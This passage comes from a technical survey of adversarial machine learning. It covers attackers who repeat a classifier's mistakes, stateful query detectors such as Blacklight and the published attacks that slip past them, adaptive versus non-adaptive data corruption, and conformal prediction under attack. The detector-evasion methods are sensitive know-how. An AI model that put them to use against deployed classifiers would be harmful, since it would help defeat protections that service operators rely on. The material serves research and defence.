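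An attacker who needs one particular wrong label has to make more submissions. Goodfellow suggests dividing the error rate $r$ by the number of classes as a rough guide. For a classifier with ten classes and a 2% error rate, the average number of submissions needed rises from 50 to 500. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and a 22% error rate, it is about 4,500, which is still far fewer than the number of images in the public test set. Speech recognition is much safer from targeted attacks of this kind because the output is a whole sentence, and the number of possible sentences is enormous.

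Repetition alone does not raise the average error rate. Suppose a non-adaptive adversary picks one natural image at random and sends it 10,000 times without looking at the answers. The model has a 2% chance of getting every copy wrong and otherwise gets them all right, so the average error rate is still 2%. The rate rises to 99.5% because an adaptive attacker uses the model's responses to find a mistake before starting to repeat.

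### Why robustness scores miss it

The usual robustness score averages over starting points drawn from $D$, so, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, it gives no worst-case guarantee. An attacker who chooses the starting point can use the same image every time. The worst-case error rate is therefore the maximum over $x$, which is 100% if there is even one mistake.

Adversarial training lowers the average error rate but does not remove every mistake, so an attacker only has to search longer for one to repeat. PubDef, the defence against transfer attacks described earlier, still misclassified 11.4% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest of 264 attacks. Someone using that attack would need to try about nine images to find a mistake.

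Adversarial training often increases error on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences increased error on the clean test set. In Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison, the best white-box adversarial training raised clean error on CIFAR-10 from 3.7% to 14.7%. An attacker looking for a misclassified image would then have to try seven images on average, instead of 27.

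Certified defences have the same gap. A certificate proves that the model's answer stays the same for every input within some distance of a given one, but it does not prove that the answer is right. If the model mislabels a clean image and a certificate covers that image, every variation within that distance gets the same wrong label, so an attacker can use a practically unlimited number of distinct copies.

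### Randomness, abstention, memory and change

Goodfellow considers several ways to make a mistake harder to reuse. One is to draw the model's answer at random from a distribution over classes that is fixed for each input. The attacker must then estimate how often the model misclassifies each candidate input, and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if the model's most likely answer for some input is wrong, the correct answer has a probability below one half, so repeating that input gives an error rate above 50% in the long run.

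A model can also abstain when it is unsure, which helps to the extent that it replaces mistakes with refusals. If abstention cut the rate of wrong answers from 2% to 0.1%, the attacked error rate over 10,000 submissions would still be 90%.

A model that stores every input and abstains whenever one comes back works better. Repeats cause no errors, and the attacked error rate is at most $r$. Goodfellow presents this as proof that a changing model can do what no fixed one can, but calls it impractical. Legitimate users also send duplicates, as when two people receive the same email and each has it checked for spam. An attacker can add a little noise to every copy, which forces the defender to reject approximate matches too. An attacker with a private copy of the model can also collect $m$ different mistakes offline and send each once, for an error rate of 100%. With $r = 2\%$ and $m = 10{,}000$,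 this means screening about 500,000 natural images, which is easy to do on one's own computer.

Goodfellow recommends a model whose decisions keep changing after deployment, quickly and unpredictably enough that even an attacker who once had a full copy soon can no longer anticipate them. He offers no design or results. Developers can test a frozen model before release, but they cannot verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing good updates. The model's boundary between classes can also move only so far from the true one before accuracy on ordinary inputs suffers. He expects no measurable benefit until defenders combine these changes with other measures, such as limiting queries, having the model abstain near the boundary, and requesting correct labels when inputs look suspicious.

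### Fewer mistakes or less useful ones

Gilmer and colleagues prefer a more conventional remedy, which is to reduce test error. They argue that anything that increases test error should count as making a system less secure, and that a classifier that errs on a larger volume of the possible inputs should only be easier to attack. But they also cite a result on one artificial high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors even in a model with a test error rate below $10^{-8}$.

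Goodfellow dissented in a subsection of the same paper. He argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, because an attacker cares how easy mistakes are to find, how reliably they repeat and whether other models share them. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image per clean image. These images have a total volume of zero, yet most undefended models misclassify a large share of them. In his 2018 overview he added that if two models have the same error volume, defenders should prefer the one that is less confident when wrong, harder to copy through queries, or wrong in ways that are worth less to an attacker.

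The arithmetic supports Goodfellow when attackers can make many attempts, and Gilmer and colleagues when attempts are few. Over 10,000 submissions, halving $r$ from 2% to 1% lowers the attacked error rate only from 99.5% to 99.0%. For an attacker with only five attempts, the same change cuts the chance of finding any mistake from 9.6% to 4.9%.

### A guarded door and a detector of fakes

Goodfellow uses two scenarios to show how much the difficulty of searching varies. In one, a guard photographs everyone who arrives at a secure building, and a face recognition system checks whether they are on a list of people allowed in. Researchers have made glasses with printed frames that fool such systems. An attacker who tests glasses at the door risks arrest each time, and returning in different pairs increases the risk. The usual average over starting points is informative here because it estimates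 the share of people who could get in by wearing adversarial glasses, and a low share deters attackers.

The deterrent weakens if the attacker can search offline, using surrogate models or a purchased copy of the same commercial system. The average error rate then gives the share of people for whom some pair of glasses works reliably. If that share is 1%, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including a suitable person, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Goodfellow argues that the difficulty of finding someone with both the right face and the right skills reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would choose glasses for such a door, since a good prosthetic disguise would fool both the system and the guard.

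In the other scenario, a platform runs a synthetic-image detector that is 99% accurate. An attacker can upload fakes from many anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags, at no risk. If the detector misses 1% of fakes, finding one that passes takes 100 uploads on average, and 300 are enough 95% of the time. The attacker rarely needs one specific image, because many different fakes could damage the same political cause. The 1% miss rate doesn't measure the harm done by a fake that passes, which can spread widely and is more credible with the detector's approval than if no detector existed.

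An offline search also lets an attacker repeat a mistake without adapting to the target's responses. Dong and colleagues' best transfer attack fooled defended models on an average of 82% of images. Someone who altered one image this way and sent it 10,000 times would, on average, have an 82% chance of causing 10,000 errors. The attack is fixed in advance, but the submissions are not independent because they are copies.

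### Services that remember queries

Several groups have since built detectors that look for approximate matches among past queries. Most target query attacks, which send many slight variations of one image while searching for a perturbation. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the earliest. Its detector stores each account's queries in compressed form, using a network trained to place similar-looking images close together. If a new query is too close on average to its nearest predecessors, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images when queried in random order. They note that the method cannot detect attacks computed offline on a surrogate, and suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training.

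Such a detector would also miss the search phase of the test set attack, because the queries in that phase are unrelated natural images. It could react only once the repetition began, and an attacker could spread the copies over many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, which a persistent attacker with several accounts could exploit. The Blacklight system instead compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects close matches. It rounds the pixel values, converts segments of the image into short codes called hashes, and counts how many match those of an earlier query. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading query attacks to as low as 0%. Researchers have proposed similar tracking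 to stop attackers from copying a model through queries, which would make an offline search harder.

The rejections helped the attacker. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used early rejections to learn how much noise a query needs to escape detection. They then drew queries with that much noise and replaced any that the service still rejected. Their best attacks raised success rates from close to 0% to almost 100% on four tracking defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector. *MalProtect* (2023) found a similar weakness in malware detection, where a query attack evaded earlier trackers more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded the paper's own tracker at most about 18% of the time.

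Attacks that use fewer queries also give a defense less to track. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an image's frequency content to choose a promising starting perturbation before making any queries, then refines it in blocks. With at most 100 queries per image and random noise added to each query, the attack fooled a classifier protected by Blacklight on 43% of images, and Blacklight never detected it. Blacklight detected 76.5% of the attacks made without the noise, and 95% to 100% of those made by each of six older methods. The attack also succeeded against four commercial image services on 75% to 100% of ImageNet photographs, with an average of about 20 queries per photograph.

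Trackers also flag harmless users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the evasions to comparing individual queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. When its detector finds at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the model's confidence in its first answer is correlated from one query to the next. A query attack produces this correlation because each query builds on earlier answers. The table shows how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in that order.

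| Sequence of 50 queries | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Random images from the dataset | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with fresh random noise each time | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Stills from a camera | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Lee and colleagues also tried Feng and colleagues' method against the similarity check alone, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. They used only 20 images per dataset, so the true success rate could be as high as 14%. Their version of the attack may also have been weak, since it never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and succeeded at most 55% of the time on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the new detector needed about 45 queries to identify an attack. Half of Liu and colleagues' successful attacks on Blacklight took no more than 26 to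 31 queries, so their attack might succeed before the new detector identified it, but neither paper tests this.

The third row of the table is good news for honest users, but it also applies to an attacker who has found a mistake and adds fresh noise to every copy. The attacker is no longer searching, so the model's confidence varies from copy to copy without any pattern over time. Lee and colleagues used harmless images in this row, but their detector checks only similarity and correlation, so it would probably let a repeated mistake through too. Blacklight's default settings would catch most such sequences, but they would also flag nearly every camera feed.

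## Corrupting a sample before or after it is drawn

An attacker who repeats a mistake works on a model that has finished training. Other attackers act earlier and corrupt the sample that an algorithm takes as input, for example by planting false records in a training set. The algorithm may be a learner or something as simple as an average. The relevant kind of adaptivity, of those distinguished at the start, is reacting to the drawn sample. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that if reacting to the sample makes attackers much stronger, keeping training data secret is a partial defence.

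### One budget for both adversaries

Blanc and Valiant describe both attackers with a single cost function. The price of changing a data point $x$ into $y$ is $\rho(x, y)$. Leaving a point alone costs nothing, and an infinite price rules a change out. The adaptive adversary sees the clean sample $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and may replace it with any $S'_1, \dots, S'_n$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(S_i, S'_i) \le 1.$$

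The non-adaptive adversary instead chooses a distribution $D'$, and the algorithm receives iid draws from it. $D'$ is within budget if each clean draw $x$ can be paired with a corrupted draw $x'$ so that the expected budget used, $E[\rho(x, x')]$, is at most 1. Such a pairing is equivalent to a perturbation function that draws $x'$ from $x$ with fresh random numbers, and $D'$ is the shifted distribution.

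Different cost functions give the standard kinds of corruption. The last column of the table gives $d$, the largest number of values a single point can take after corruption, including its original value.

| Corruption | Price of an allowed change | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a share $\eta$ of the points | $1/\eta$ | Number of possible data points |
| Flip a share $\eta$ of two-valued labels | $1/\eta$ | 2 |
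| Delete a share $\eta$ of the points | $1/\eta$ | 2 |
| Add points until they make up a share $\eta$ | 0, but only in reserved empty places | About the number of possible data points |

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, distinguish the two adversaries by the order of quantifiers. Against a non-adaptive adversary, an algorithm must, for each allowed corrupted distribution $D'$, succeed with high probability on a sample from $D'$. To withstand an adaptive adversary, it must, with high probability over the clean sample, succeed on every allowed corruption of that sample.

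### Running the algorithm on a random subset

For some algorithms the second requirement is far harder to meet. Blanc and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that takes fair coin tosses and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses and the attacker may change 1% of them. An adaptive attacker can control the output by counting the heads, then changing at most 50 tosses to reach a multiple of 100, or one toss to move off it. A non-adaptive attacker can only bias the coin to between 49% and 51% heads. The number of heads still varies by about 50 through chance, so its last two digits are nearly uniform and the algorithm accepts about 1% of the time whatever the bias.

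Suppose the defender instead collects 1,000,000 tosses, of which the attacker may change 10,000, and runs the same algorithm on 10,000 tosses picked at random. The attacker can still fix the total number of heads exactly, but the number in the random subset again varies by about 50, so the algorithm accepts about 1% of the time. The adaptive attacker has no more influence than the non-adaptive one, as long as he can't predict which tosses the defender will pick.

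Blanc and Valiant prove that this repair works for every algorithm and every cost function. If the original algorithm takes $n$ points, the defender collects

$$m = O\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{e^4}\right)$$

points and runs the algorithm on $n$ of them, chosen at random. Take any yes-or-no check of the output, such as whether an estimate is accurate enough. The highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can bring about is then within $e$ of the highest that the non-adaptive adversary can bring about against the original algorithm. The same holds for the lowest. The new algorithm is also fast if the original was.

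The bound is too large to help choose a sample size. For an attacker who deletes points, with $n = 100$ and $e = 0.1$, it comes to about 500 billion points even if the hidden constant is 1. However, the 2022 paper does prove a limit on how much any other general method could improve on subsampling. If any algorithm can match the original's performance against the adaptive adversary using $m$ points, then subsampling can do so using on the order of $m^2$.

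Many algorithms don't need subsampling. Blanc and colleagues proved that seeing the sample gives an attacker essentially no advantage against statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages to within some tolerance. Every algorithm they knew of with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form. But the order matters for some practical methods. They cite a way of selecting features with the Lasso, a kind of regression that drops weak predictors. It succeeds when the attacker commits first but often picks the wrong features when the attacker adds points after seeing the data, a failure that subsampling would fix.

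### Why a random subset is enough

One half of the proof shows that the adaptive adversary can imitate the non-adaptive one. He sees the clean points and draws a corrupted version of each from the pairing. Because the pairing stays within the budget only on average, he sometimes has to undo a few changes. On average he undoes changes to at most about $5\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ points, so a random subset of $n$ points contains one of these with probability at most about $5n/\sqrt{m}$.

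The other half is harder, since an adaptive adversary can produce samples that no single non-adaptive adversary can. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses, the attacker may change half of them, and the algorithm looks at two. The adaptive attacker changes every toss to whichever result was more common, so the algorithm sees two heads half the time and two tails the other half. No iid distribution produces this pattern. But a non-adaptive attacker could get the same result by flipping a coin beforehand to choose between "all heads" and "all tails". Choosing at random between two fixed plans does no more damage on average than using the better one, so a single non-adaptive adversary can do at least as much damage.

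Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, a random choice among non-adaptive plans can always closely imitate the adaptive adversary. They find these plans by sorting the possible corrupted samples into groups according to the values of $k$ randomly chosen points. Within each group, the remaining points must be nearly independent, and their common distribution must nearly respect the budget.

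The pinning lemma, known from statistical physics and computer science, shows that revealing a moderate number of points makes most small sets of the others nearly independent. In the coin example, revealing a single toss is enough because it shows whether the attacker chose heads or tails. The sets must be small because the remaining dependence among $n$ points is of order $n\sqrt{\ln d / k}$.

Groups must be large to keep the corruption in each one within budget. The corrupted points stay within budget on average over all possible samples, but may exceed it in a small group. In the extreme case, each group holds one sample, and the subset consists of nearly independent draws from a list of $m$ values. If the clean distribution is uniform over a much larger set, no distribution allowed by the budget is concentrated on so few values. The error from exceeding the budget within groups is of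 order $n\sqrt{k \ln d / m}$.

Making the first error at most $e$ requires a $k$ of about $n^2 \ln d / e^2$. Putting this $k$ into the second error and solving for $m$ gives $n^4 (\ln d)^2 / e^4$, the size in the theorem.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise? (2025)* applies the theorem to learning from corrupted examples, where "nasty noise" means that an adversary sees the sample and then replaces a share of it. The theorem lets a learner built for a fixed shift in the distribution also handle nasty noise.

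### How many more points adaptivity costs

An equivalence up to a fourth power still allows a large practical difference. Canonne and colleagues were the first to prove a gap in sample size, in a basic task called Gaussian mean testing. The defender receives points with $p$ coordinates and must decide whether they come from a standard normal distribution or from a normal distribution whose mean has length at least $\alpha$. The usual test adds up the points and rejects the standard normal if the sum is unusually long. Without an attacker, it needs about $\sqrt{p}/\alpha^2$ points.

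An example shows how much an attacker gains by seeing the other points. Let $p = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 500$, so that the test errs less than 5% of the time without an attack. The attacker adds one point to standard normal data and gives it a length of 100, which is typical for such data. If he has seen the sample, he points it in the direction of the sum of the others. This raises the sum's squared length by about 447,000, more than the 250,000 that a genuine mean of length 1 would add, and causes a false alarm. If he has to choose the point in advance, it will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the sum. The squared length then changes by only about 4,500, which is negligible compared with the chance variation of about 71,000.

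Better tests resist both attackers, so the question is how many points the best possible test needs. With a share $\eta$ of corrupted points, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the answers are

$$n_{\text{adaptive}} \approx \max\left(\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\alpha^2},\; \frac{p\,\eta^2}{\alpha^4}\right),$$

$$n_{\text{non-adaptive}} \approx \max\left(\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\alpha^2},\; \frac{p\,\eta^3}{\alpha^4},\; \min\left(\frac{p^{2/3}\eta^{2/3}}{\alpha^{8/3}},\; \frac{p\,\eta}{\alpha^2}\right)\right).$$

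When $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are both around $1/\sqrt{p}$, the formulas give a sample size of $p^2$ for an adaptive attacker and $p^{1.5}$ for a non-adaptive one. A test that needs $n$ points against an attacker who commits before seeing the data therefore needs about $n^{4/3}$ against one who sees the data first. For $p = 10{,}000$, the requirement rises from one million points to 100 million.

The gap remains when both attackers can only add points, so it does not come from choosing which clean points to delete. It also does not require the committed points to be iid, because the non-adaptive attacker in this work may make his points depend on one another, as long as they don't depend on the clean ones.

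However, secrecy may be of little practical use to a defender. The gap is absent when the task is to estimate the mean rather than test it, since both attackers then force a sample of about $p/\alpha^2$. It also seems to disappear for fast algorithms. The test that works with the smaller sample takes an impractical amount of computation. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that works with the larger sample, along with evidence that no fast test can do better, even against an attacker who commits first.

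Blanc and Valiant give a simpler example with a larger gap. The data are uniform draws from an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to $M$, and the task is to estimate the subset's size when the attacker can delete half the data. A non-adaptive attacker deletes half of the distribution beforehand, which at most doubles the chance that two draws match and never lowers it. The defender can therefore estimate the size by counting matching pairs, and on the order of $\sqrt{M}$ draws are enough. A sample of 1,000 draws contains about 0.5 to 1 matching pairs if the subset has a million members, and about 50 to 100 if it has 10,000.

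Out of 2,000 draws from a subset of 10,000, about 360 share their value with another draw. An adaptive attacker deletes those and enough others to leave 1,000 distinct numbers, which look like 1,000 draws from a subset of a million. Against this attacker, the defender needs a sample of order $M$, up to logarithmic factors. The increase in sample size doesn't come from the size of the domain, since $d$ is only 2 for deletions.

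Other tasks have almost no gap between the two attackers. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing (2026)* studies a defender who only has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. It shows that when the corrupted share is not too small, the defender needs a similar number of samples against either attacker, after a slight adjustment of that share.

### A class that only the adaptive adversary makes unlearnable

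In an infinite domain, an attacker who sees the sample can make an otherwise solvable task impossible. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath construct a class of distributions that is learnable when a non-adaptive attacker adds points, but that no sample is large enough to learn when the attacker is adaptive.

Each distribution in the class has three parts. Most draws return the same uninformative point. A small share, roughly $1/j$, are uniform draws from some finite set $B$. A much smaller share return an indicator, a point that identifies the distribution. Without an attacker, learning is easy because the learner can keep drawing until it gets an indicator.

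An adaptive attacker who can delete slightly more than this smallest share of points can remove every indicator, leaving the learner with only draws from $B$. If $B$ is enormous compared with the sample, these draws never repeat, so the learner cannot distinguish them from draws from a much smaller subset of $B$. Confusing the two gives the learner an error of about $1/(2j)$. The construction makes indicators so rare that this error is many times the share of points the attacker deleted.

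An attacker who can only add points can cause the same confusion with false indicators. He looks at the draws from $B$, picks a much smaller subset that contains all of them, and adds about as many indicators for this subset as there are genuine ones for $B$. Both candidates then fit the data, so the learner can't tell which one the attacker planted.

A non-adaptive attacker has to name his false sets before the sample is drawn, so the learner can test each one on further draws, almost all of which will fall outside a small false subset. Ben-David and colleagues proved the general result in 2023: any class learnable from clean data is also learnable when a non-adaptive attacker adds points.

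The result is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, by which enough extra data should neutralize the adaptive attacker, because the sample size they require grows with $\ln d$, and in an infinite domain an attacker who adds points has infinitely many to choose from. In a finite domain, the trick fails once the sample is large enough. Each indicator is a point of the domain, so the attacker has at most about $d$ false sets available. A false set that covers half of $B$ contains all $t$ draws from $B$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so when $t$ is well above $\log_2 d$, probably none of the available sets contains them all. The same logarithm appeared earlier with the attacker who picks the best of 1,000 prepared patterns after seeing the test images.

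Blanc and Valiant also show that subsampling cannot avoid this dependence, because for some algorithms it needs a sample that grows with the logarithm of the number of permitted changes. Lechner, Bie and Kamath describe their task as somewhat contrived, so the task is better evidence about the theorem's limits than about the risks to ordinary learners.

### Small changes to every point

The attackers so far left most of the sample alone and changed the rest without limit. Adversarial examples usually involve small changes to every point. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) studies this case with the Wasserstein-2 distance. The size $\epsilon$ of a perturbation is the root-mean-square distance that points move.

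Three attackers differ in how they move the points in a sample. The first moves every point by the same amount. The second moves each point independently according to one fixed rule, and so is a non-adaptive adversary. The third coordinates the changes across the whole sample. All three may know the true value the defender is trying to estimate.

For estimating the mean of data with $p$ coordinates, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible worst-case expected squared error is exactly $\epsilon^2 + p\sigma^2/n$ under a constant shift and $(\epsilon + \sigma\sqrt{p/n})^2$ under coordinated changes. Under independent changes it is $\epsilon^2 + p\sigma^2/(n-1)$, except when $\epsilon$ is very small. The table gives values for $n = 100$, $p = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, where the error without an attack is 0.0100.

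| Size of the changes $\epsilon$ | Same shift for all | Independent changes | Coordinated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 | 0.0121 |
| 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 1.0100 | 1.0101 | 1.2100 |

Coordination can at most double the squared error. The sample mean misses the true value slightly by chance. A coordinated attacker sees the direction of the miss and pushes every point further that way, so if the shift and the chance error have sizes $a$ and $b$, the squared error is $(a + b)^2$. An attacker who doesn't know the direction shifts the wrong way half the time, so the average squared error is about $a^2 + b^2$. The ratio reaches 2 when the shift and the chance error are equally large, as in the middle row, and approaches 1 as the sample grows.

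These limits apply to the average movement, whereas an adversarial image usually has to stay within a fixed distance of the original. With normally distributed data and no point allowed to move by more than 0.1, the coordinated attack on the sample mean causes an error of about 0.036, while a non-adaptive attacker can cause at most 0.0201. The coordinated attack's advantage is therefore slightly smaller than when only the average movement is limited.

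The ordinary sample mean is the best estimator against all three attackers, whatever the size of the changes. When an attacker can instead replace a few points, one extreme value can ruin the mean, so defenders use medians and similar estimators.

Chao and Dobriban obtain a similar result for linear regression, in which the attacker alters the outcomes but not the predictors. Least squares is exactly optimal for prediction, with an error of $(\epsilon + \sigma\sqrt{p/n})^2$ for $p$ predictors and $n$ outcomes. For 10 predictors, 100 outcomes, $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack raises the error from 0.10 to 0.17. For estimating the coefficients, least squares is within a factor of four of optimal. The regression results can't show how much coordination helps the attacker, because they treat all the outcomes as a single observation and so don't distinguish independent changes from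 coordinated ones.

The usual estimator is not always the best. Suppose we want to find the centre of an interval of length 1 from data distributed uniformly on it. Without an attack, the midpoint between the smallest and largest values is far more accurate than the mean. An attacker who sees the sample can use his whole budget to move the smallest value. With $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, he can move it outwards by 0.1, because each point has only a 1% chance of being the one he moves. The midpoint's squared error rises about fiftyfold, to 0.0025, while the mean's squared error is at most 0.0015 under any coordinated attack of this size. For medium-sized changes, the best achievable error in this problem is unknown.

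### Shifts of plus or minus $a$

An attack that changes every point may also be detectable, as it can be in the batches of images that MMD tests compare. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers $n$ numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and an attacker who must move each one up or down by exactly $a$.

If the attacker chooses the directions without looking at the numbers, a test based on the sum of squares can detect the attack, because the sum rises by $a^2$ per number on average. With a million numbers and $a = 0.1$, the sum rises by 10,000, about seven times its typical chance variation. In general, the test works if $a$ shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. For a million numbers, $n^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03.

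An attacker who looks at the numbers first can hide much larger shifts. Smirnov proves that for large samples, a reliable test for a shift of $a = c/\sqrt{\ln n}$ exists if $c > \pi$, and none exists if $c < \pi/\sqrt{2}$. For a million numbers, the thresholds are shifts of 0.85 and 0.60. By his formulas, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test at $a = 0.5$ add up to at least 99.6%, compared with 100% for guessing. Collecting more data hardly helps, since a billion numbers lower the thresholds only to 0.69 and 0.49.

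To stay hidden, the attacker moves each number up or down by $a$, with probabilities that depend on the number's value. He chooses these probabilities so that, for every $x$, as much probability moves from $x$ to $x + a$ as moves back. With $a = 0.5$, for instance, numbers near $0.25$ can move to near $-0.25$, and vice versa. The altered numbers are therefore still iid standard normal. The scheme requires leaving a small share of the numbers in place, about three in a billion at $a = 0.5$.

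The test that works for larger shifts divides the number line into strips of width $a$, one centred on zero, and colours them alternately black and white. Shifting a number by $a$ in either direction changes its colour. Clean numbers fall slightly more often on the colour of the central strip, so the attack reverses this imbalance. The imbalance is about 0.3% at $a = 0.9$, which is large enough to detect with a million numbers, but only three in a billion at $a = 0.5$, which is too small to detect with that many. If the attacker may leave some numbers unshifted, he can hide larger shifts too. At $a = 2$, leaving slightly more than 37% of them unshifted is enough.

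Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, replaces the coloured strips with a smooth function,

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(\frac{\pi x_i}{a}\right).$$

Moving a number by any odd multiple of $a$ reverses the sign of its cosine, so the attack turns a usually positive sum into a usually negative one. The test disproved a conjecture about when such attacks are detectable. *Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) found the detection threshold for highly symmetric sets of allowed changes and conjectured a formula for other sets. The formula, called the focused width, measures the complexity of a collection of directions such that every allowed change moves the data noticeably along at least one of them. For shifts of plus or minus $a$, Huang shows that the focused width stays at about 0.80 for any $n$, while the true threshold falls towards zero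 like $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. The formula does not account for tests that depend on a repeating pattern instead of a direction.

Huang calls an attacker who looks at the data first an insider, and one who doesn't an outsider. These terms do not match adaptive and non-adaptive as defined at the start. The outsider is weaker than a non-adaptive adversary, because he cannot use even a number's own value when changing it. Smirnov's insider strategy changes each number separately, using only its value and fresh random numbers. Apart from the few numbers that should stay in place, which the attacker can move either way, this strategy is a perturbation function that he could fix before the data exist. The large difference between 0.03 and 0.60 therefore comes from looking at the point he is altering, without looking at the rest of the sample.

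A simpler example is to replace every standard normal number $x$ by $-x$, which moves the numbers by a root-mean-square distance of 2 but leaves their distribution unchanged. No test can detect this, even though the rule is fixed in advance. Both tricks require knowing the clean distribution exactly, and nobody knows the distribution of photographs that well. Neither trick has to fool a classifier as well as avoid detection.

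### Attacks on later inputs

The attackers in these theorems may know the algorithm, but they finish corrupting the sample before the algorithm runs. An attacker on a deployed model studies the trained model or its answers before choosing the next input. Blanc and colleagues note that research on online learning uses "adaptive" for this second kind of attacker, who changes the inputs in response to the algorithm's earlier behaviour.

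Subsampling doesn't help against an attacker who finds one mistake and keeps repeating it, because a random subset of the submissions has the same expected error rate as all of them together. The corruption budget doesn't limit this attacker either, because he supplies every input himself. Subsampling the training data would give the defender a different model, and the attacker would search that one for a mistake.

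## Guarantees for attacked inputs: prediction sets and abstention

A model's error rate under attack measures how often its answers are wrong but doesn't identify which ones. Two methods can flag uncertainty about a particular input and still provide provable guarantees. In conformal prediction, the model returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In selective classification, the model may abstain. The simplest guarantee for prediction sets under attack requires the defender to run the attacker's perturbation function on labelled examples. A learner that may abstain, and that receives its test inputs before answering, can have a guarantee without running that function.

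### From scores to a set of labels

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, describe the standard version, split conformal prediction. It starts from a trained classifier, $n$ labelled calibration examples that played no part in training, and a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when the label $y$ looks wrong for the input $x$. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. To cover the correct label with probability $1 - \alpha$, the defender takes three steps:

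1. Compute the score of the correct label for each calibration example.
2. Sort these scores and let the threshold $\tau$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and output all labels that score at most $\tau$.

With 999 calibration examples and a 90% target, $\tau$ is the 900th smallest score. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.7, and the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox". The scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}.

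If the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, the score of the test example's correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The set contains that label when its score has rank at most $k$. Without ties, this has probability $k/(n+1)$, which is exactly 90% when $n = 999$ and $k = 900$. The proof doesn't assume that the classifier is good, so a bad classifier gets the same coverage, but with larger sets.

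### Calibrating on attacked examples

An attack usually pushes the correct label out of the prediction set by raising its score. A defender who knows the perturbation function $A$ can apply it to the calibration examples before computing $\tau$. The altered calibration and test examples are then all iid from $D_A$, and the same proof gives 90% coverage against $A$. The attack may use full knowledge of the classifier, which was fixed before calibration, but it must not use $\tau$, because $\tau$ depends on all the calibration examples.

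Suppose the correct label's score is standard normal on clean examples and an attack adds 1 to it. With plenty of clean calibration data, the threshold for 90% coverage is 1.28. An attacked score stays below that threshold only if the clean score is below 0.28, so coverage falls to 61%. Calibrating on attacked examples moves the threshold to 2.28 and restores 90% coverage. If the attacker later finds an attack that adds 2, coverage falls to 61% again.

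The last column of the table shows the downside of a higher threshold, assuming that there are ten classes and that each of the nine wrong labels has a normally distributed score with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.

| Calibration data | Coverage, no attack | Coverage, attack adds 1 | Coverage, attack adds 2 | Labels per clean input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 61% | 24% | 1.3 |
| Attack that adds 1 | 98.9% | 90% | 61% | 3.1 |
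| Attack that adds 2 | Over 99.9% | 98.9% | 90% | 6.5 |

In this example, overestimating the attack only makes the sets larger than necessary. Real networks can behave differently.

### When the attack is stronger or weaker than expected

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied a defender who knows the type of attack but not its strength. Let $\epsilon_{\text{cal}}$ be the strength used in calibration and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ the strength of the real attack. For weak attacks, a first-order approximation gives

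$$\text{coverage} \approx 1 - \alpha + g\,c\,(\epsilon_{\text{cal}} - \epsilon_{\text{test}}).$$

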